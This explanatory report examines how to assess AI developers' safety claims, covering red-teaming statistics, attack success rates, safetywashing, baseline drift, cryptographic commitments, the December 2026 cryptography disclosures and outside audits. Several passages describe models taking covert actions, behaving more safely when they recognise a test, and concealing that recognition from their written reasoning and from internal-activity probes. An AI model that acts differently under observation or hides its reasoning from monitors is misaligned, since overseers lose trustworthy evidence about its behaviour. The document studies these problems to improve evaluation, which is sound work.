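Counting prompts instead of responses can also change the result. For Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. Between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful by this measure, so the rate per response could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

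A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a failed campaign is nine times more likely with the acceptable model. Equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the harm rates were 0.1% for the unsafe model and 0.05% for the acceptable one. Two independent failed campaigns would be 81 times more likely with the acceptable model.

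A campaign in which an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial because the messages are not independent. Testers also need to know how often the method succeeds against both unsafe and acceptable models. If it succeeded 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would be only 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking one they know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

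A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the test supports the same limit for real use only if someone can show that the test prompts are like those the model will receive. When Kaur compared two common test sets with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most users aren't attackers, so the test sets may still represent real attacks well.

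### Models that recognise a test

Models can recognise a test, and this evaluation awareness may make them look safer than they are, just as patients in a drug trial may behave better because they know doctors are watching.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from scheming. They found that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions, as reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Covert actions could therefore fall after training partly because the model has become better at noticing tests.

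A model's measured rate of covert action can fall just because the model recognises more tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 20% of the others. Before training, it recognises 10% of the tests, and afterwards it recognises 40%. Its overall rate of covert action falls from 18.2% to 12.8%, even though its behaviour in each situation has not changed. To show a real improvement, the developer would have to show that covert action fell in the runs where the model did not recognise the test.

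It is hard to tell which runs those are. Developers usually count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 2.3% of the time. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The newer model was better at recognising tests but less likely to mention them. Asking is an imperfect measure too, since the question may raise a suspicion the model didn't have earlier.

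Examining a model's internal activity does not yet reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a § sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to discuss this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. One was linear probes, which had caught nearly all deceptive answers in the experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite. A model trained this way may differ from an ordinary one, but this one relied on fairly obvious clues, which should have made the sign easier to predict.

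How much awareness of being tested affects behaviour is also uncertain. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. A model that behaved well only under observation should have complied more often when told that the situation was real than when told about the grader. Both introductions may have made the request seem more serious.

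Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models, and one complied 30 points more often. Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results overstate how safe models are in real use. But their data suggest that the error can go either way, because a test that seems hypothetical could make a model look less safe than it is. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a model's answers with and without an introduction were statistically significant.

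Testers can run each scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and some built from real user requests, and publish the results separately. If the new model is safer only in the obvious tests, the developer hasn't shown that it is safer in use. After release, the developer can compare the test results with the rate of failures it finds in real conversations.

### Ability that passes for safety

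Many safety tests also reward general ability. A model with broader knowledge makes fewer false statements, and one with better reading comprehension is less likely to misunderstand an instruction. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the safety tests rose closely with ability. They used the term *safetywashing* for cases where a company presents such a gain as progress on safety.

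The models in that study are now old, but critics have recently described a related problem. Kaur points out that SafetyBench, which developers use to support claims about safe deployment, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model can pick the safe answer from a list and still behave differently when a user asks it to do something harmful.

A developer can check whether a safety gain merely reflects greater general ability by comparing safety scores with an index of that ability. Suppose that, among earlier models, a truthfulness score rose by two points for every one-point rise in the index. A new model scores four points higher on the index and nine points higher on truthfulness. The rise in ability would predict eight of those nine points. That leaves one point for the new safety training, and a one-point difference may be noise.

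The nine-point gain is still real, and users benefit from fewer false answers whatever the cause. The check matters when a company claims that its safety research is working, or that safety is keeping up with the growing danger of its models. The same rise in ability that makes a model more truthful can also make it better at hacking.

Training can also make models better at recognising tests. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved this skill more than increasing the model's size did. A developer that improves a model's general training could therefore get better safety scores without making the model behave more safely.

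### Why attack success rates from different studies don't compare

Developers often support a safety claim with an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that attackers got the model to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported a rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival method. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and counting the most promising one, while the 31% came from generating only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

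Repeating a plain harmful request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent such requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, and for 83% of them at least one response was graded harmful. The best attack in another study had an 88% success rate on the same model, though with a different grader.

The requests in a safety test may not be harmful. One study listed ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones could look less safe on such a list.

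Grading errors can also make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose attacks succeed against both models half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first model, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. Grading errors can differ between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which automatic graders often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

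Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 2 in 10,000 requests and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the grader will flag about 12 answers per 10,000. If a new model halves the true failure rate, that number will fall only from 12 to 11. People therefore have to check every flagged answer, and a sample of the others to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

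The choice of grader can determine whether a study finds an effect. Nayan and colleagues first graded their models' answers by searching for keywords and found one significant effect among 140 comparisons, but they found 21 when they used an AI model as the grader. Testers who compare two models' attack success rates should therefore use the same grader for both and measure its errors on each model separately.

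### When each model only has to match the last

The EU gives developers a reason to claim that a model is no less safe than another. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, a company that follows the code can do less testing and can skip outside evaluation for the risk in question.

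The code requires that the reference model has gone through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code came out, and that the developer knows it well. The new model must do no more than slightly better on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk. Comparing the new model with a reference model saves effort when a company releases a smaller or slightly revised version of a model it has already tested thoroughly.

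The exception for older models is weaker, because being on the market doesn't show that a model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often argue that a system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody has certified the baseline. A drug company would have the same problem if it compared a new drug with an old one that had never beaten a placebo.

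Even a well-tested baseline can drift if each new model becomes the standard for the next. For example, if each new heart drug had to keep only half the benefit of the previous one, a benefit of 2.1 points could shrink to about 0.26 after three generations. The EU's code limits this risk because a model assessed through the shortcut hasn't had the full assessment required of a reference model. There is no such limit when a company just announces that each release is "as safe as our last model."

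Suppose a company's first model fails on 1% of harmful requests, and each new model may be up to 20% worse than the last. After five releases, the failure rate could be 2.5%. Testers would need about 43,000 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first 20% increase, but only about 1,200 to detect the total rise by comparing the fifth new model with the original. A company can guard against this drift by keeping the original model available and testing every new model against both it and the previous one. If the company had also set an overall limit of 1.5%, the third release in this example would have exceeded it.

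## Checking evidence that the developer will not publish

An outsider needs the prompts, the answers and the model to check a failure rate of 1%. A developer may have good reasons to withhold all three. A list of working attacks helps attackers, a set of hard questions about viruses could guide a terrorist, and a training method is worth money to competitors. In Europe, a patent owner who keeps the test protocol secret gets no credit for the results. If regulators applied that rule to security flaws, a developer would have to publish instructions for an attack or have its warning ignored.

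Computer security has a usual compromise, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits while the maker fixes it, and then publishes. Until then, outsiders have to rely on partial checks:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash (a short code calculated from a document) | The document existed by that date and has not changed since | Whether the document is true |
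| Live demonstration | The developer can do what it claims on a target an outsider chose | Who or what found the method |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret solution passes a published test | Whether the test matches the claim |
| Confidential government review | Officials accept the claim | How thoroughly they checked it |
| Outside evaluator with access | How the model did in the evaluator's tests | Anything the evaluator could not test |
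| Audit | Whether the company's records and practices match its statements | Deception that the auditor's access could not expose |
| Publication on a set date | Anyone can examine the evidence after that date | Whether to believe the claim before then |

### Committing to a secret document

A *hash function* turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. A company that publishes the hash of a secret report has made a *cryptographic commitment*. When the company releases the report, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published hash.

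In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published such hashes for unfixed flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, acknowledging that secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". One hash, for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, is 56 characters long, or 224 bits. To cheat, Anthropic would need two documents with the same hash, so that it could decide later which one to reveal. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 160 million years at a billion billion attempts a second.

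Anthropic could have hashed a mistaken report, or one about a flaw that an engineer had found without the model. A hash also can't show how many other reports turned out to be wrong. A company could commit to ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Readers should therefore count the hashes and expect the company to reveal the document behind each one.

Short secrets need extra protection. If a company hashed only the name of an algorithm it had broken, and 50 algorithms were in wide use, anyone could hash all 50 names and find the match. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

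A commitment is most useful with a deadline. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. By December 5, that deadline had passed for every flaw it reported before late July, so outsiders can check whether it kept its promise for those flaws. But the 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a flaw still waiting for human review has no fixed deadline.

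### Proving a result without revealing the method

Sometimes a company can prove that an attack works without publishing it. If it claims to have broken a digital signature scheme, an outsider can create a new key, choose a message and ask for a forged signature. Breaks of this kind are easy to verify, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Its example is an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK.

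A partial weakness in a cipher is harder to demonstrate. Suppose a new method cuts the work of breaking the cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. The method is 268 million times faster, but at a billion billion steps a second it would still take about 40,000 years, so experts have to check the reasoning instead of running the attack. A computer-checked proof helps, though someone must also confirm that it proves the right theorem.

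A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how Google used one. Google had designed smaller circuits (sequences of operations) with which a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. It published the size of the circuits and a proof that they exist, but kept the designs secret. The proof does not cover Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the attack in minutes, because that estimate also depends on assumptions about hardware.

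Gidney, who had found the improvement, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that needed similar resources about two months later. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Keegan Ryan found bugs in Google's proof software that allowed it to accept invalid circuits. Google has since fixed the bugs.

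Gidney argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem and assures them that a solution exists, and concludes, "We should just publish openly." Schrottenloher's work is strong evidence that Google's claim was true, but weaker evidence against secrecy in general, because Google had already published the main clues. Two months could be long enough to fix a browser, but replacing the cryptography used across the internet takes years.

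Zero-knowledge proofs also work only when a program can test the secret. A program can check whether a circuit gives the right answers, but it can't confirm that a protocol for making a virus would work in a laboratory. Somebody the public trusts has to see the details to check a claim like that.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that one of the agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers.

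Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

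An outsider can reasonably accept that a real weakness exists, because a senior technical official would risk a good deal by vouching for a false discovery. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, also quotes Whitehouse saying that it concerned algorithms "currently in use".

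The British confirmation may not be independent of the American one. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who made it. If British experts relied on the NSA's analysis, the two governments' statements are little more than one piece of evidence. Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies describe weaknesses that they found separately, so the confirmation may not cover all of them.

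Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. An expensive step like this is more convincing than a press statement. But the error-cost rule would justify it even if a practical attack were unlikely, so little can be inferred from it about how serious the weaknesses are.

The public evidence on that point is thin. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, published before the joint statement, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possible explanations:

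1. Someone has found a better attack on the mathematical problems behind today's cryptography.
2. Someone has found a better way for a quantum computer to attack them.
3. Someone has improved quantum error correction, so that a smaller quantum computer would be enough.

Postlethwaite said that no public evidence favoured any of them. The joint statement makes the third unlikely, since better error correction would not be a weakness in the mathematics of the cryptography. It leaves open whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and Whitehouse declined to say. Postlethwaite said that an efficient attack would be "fairly serious" if it could run on ordinary computers.

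Press reports only slightly narrow down what the unpublished result could be. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the research did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. Even if the sources are right, the research could still have weakened RSA-2048.

The official reassurances also differ. The US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which would still be true if an attacker could hit a few valuable targets. Whitehouse went further, saying there was no immediate threat, and did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery. Both governments have reason to avoid a panic, so their agreement is only moderate evidence of safety.

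The evidence about AI is even weaker. The companies say that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, but not how much the models did, what people supplied or how many attempts failed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The companies don't compare the unreleased models with Mythos Preview or any other baseline, so an outsider can't tell whether they are a capability jump over it. Outsiders also can't confirm that the two companies worked separately, because the companies withheld the dates. The joint account is mild evidence that they did, since either rival could have refused to sign if the other had copied its work.

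The companies could strengthen their account without naming an algorithm. They could publish the hash of a dated report that includes the models' logs, and ask outside cryptographers to review the report in confidence. Anthropic had done something similar that same week. It showed outside cryptographers and the US government its results on lattice cryptography, on which some post-quantum methods rely, before publishing them.

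A publication date is harder to set than it was for the April software flaws, because fixing a mathematical weakness requires users to change algorithms rather than install a patch. The NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, so the evidence might have to stay secret for years.

Many readers can act without the unpublished evidence. A bank, for example, can start moving to post-quantum cryptography now, because governments already recommended the move and all three of Postlethwaite's explanations support it. But a regulator who wants to know how good the unreleased models are at breaking codes needs a confidential briefing.

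### What makes outside review count

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the developer and the evaluator usually negotiate a private contract. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes.

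Before relying on an outside review, a reader should be able to answer these questions:

| Condition | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Independence | Who pays the evaluator, and could the developer replace it after a bad result? |
| Choice of tests | Did the evaluator choose the tests and thresholds, or only confirm the developer's? |
| Time | How long did the evaluator have, and could its findings still have changed the release? |
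| Model version | Did it test the version that people will use, and which safeguards were on? |
| Logs | Could it read complete records, including the developer's own failed and discarded runs? |
| Freedom to publish | Could the developer delay, cut or block the report? |

The version tested matters even when the evaluator is a government body. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's April tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

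Evaluators' freedom to publish can matter more than their number. Suppose each of five independent evaluators has a 60% chance of detecting that a dangerous model is dangerous, and never raises a false alarm. If the developer can suppress reports, it can present a clean one whenever at least one evaluator misses the danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A safe model would always get a clean report, so a clean report is only 1.08 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. With a single evaluator who must publish, the ratio is 2.5. If all five must publish and all five reports are clean, it is about 98.

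A developer still needs a chance to correct mistakes and remove dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. The evaluator should also state publicly whether the redacted passages support its conclusion. METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust.

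Payment is harder to fix, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for other ways of paying auditors.

### Reporting standards and assurance levels

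Developers can describe how they ran a test without publishing its questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. A developer that follows STREAM states, among other things:

- the number of questions, and how it graded the answers
- the exact model version, and which safeguards were active
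- how it elicited the model's best performance
- the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the score
- which results would have disproved its conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them

Little of this information would help someone make a weapon. If a detail might help, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

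OpenAI's hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra would have failed the first item because OpenAI did not state the number of questions. STREAM does not formally cover that kind of test, but most of its items apply just as well. A report can meet every item and still describe a bad test, because McCaslin and colleagues designed the checklist to assess only the reporting. An expert still has to decide whether the questions were hard enough and the elicitation strong enough.

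Audits vary even more than reports, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. For the leading developers, the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which gives auditors more non-public information and has them assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

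A regulator therefore can't treat a current audit as proof that a developer hid nothing. Its findings may also go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they make an auditor disclose how much it took on trust.

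### Delay, cost and small developers

Outside checks take time, and they cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $500,000 audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $5 million. If every claim needed such an audit, only large developers could afford to announce their results.

Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since they can also release dangerous models. It makes more sense to match the check to what people will use the claim for. A start-up that advertises a better coding assistant could publish its test conditions and let customers try the product. If the same start-up wanted a regulator to accept that its model can't help someone make a virus, it would need an outside evaluator with full access.

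Barrett and colleagues note that in safety engineering, moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. They also warn against judging rigour by the amount of paperwork. Companies work under time pressure and can now generate documents with AI, so a polished safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances and revise the argument when challenged. A regulator could ask an executive such questions in an afternoon, although the researchers have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers.

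Small companies could also share the work of checking. Hundreds of them may build products on the same model, and each would otherwise have to investigate it separately. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model itself, which customers could include in their own safety cases. Developers do not currently make these available.
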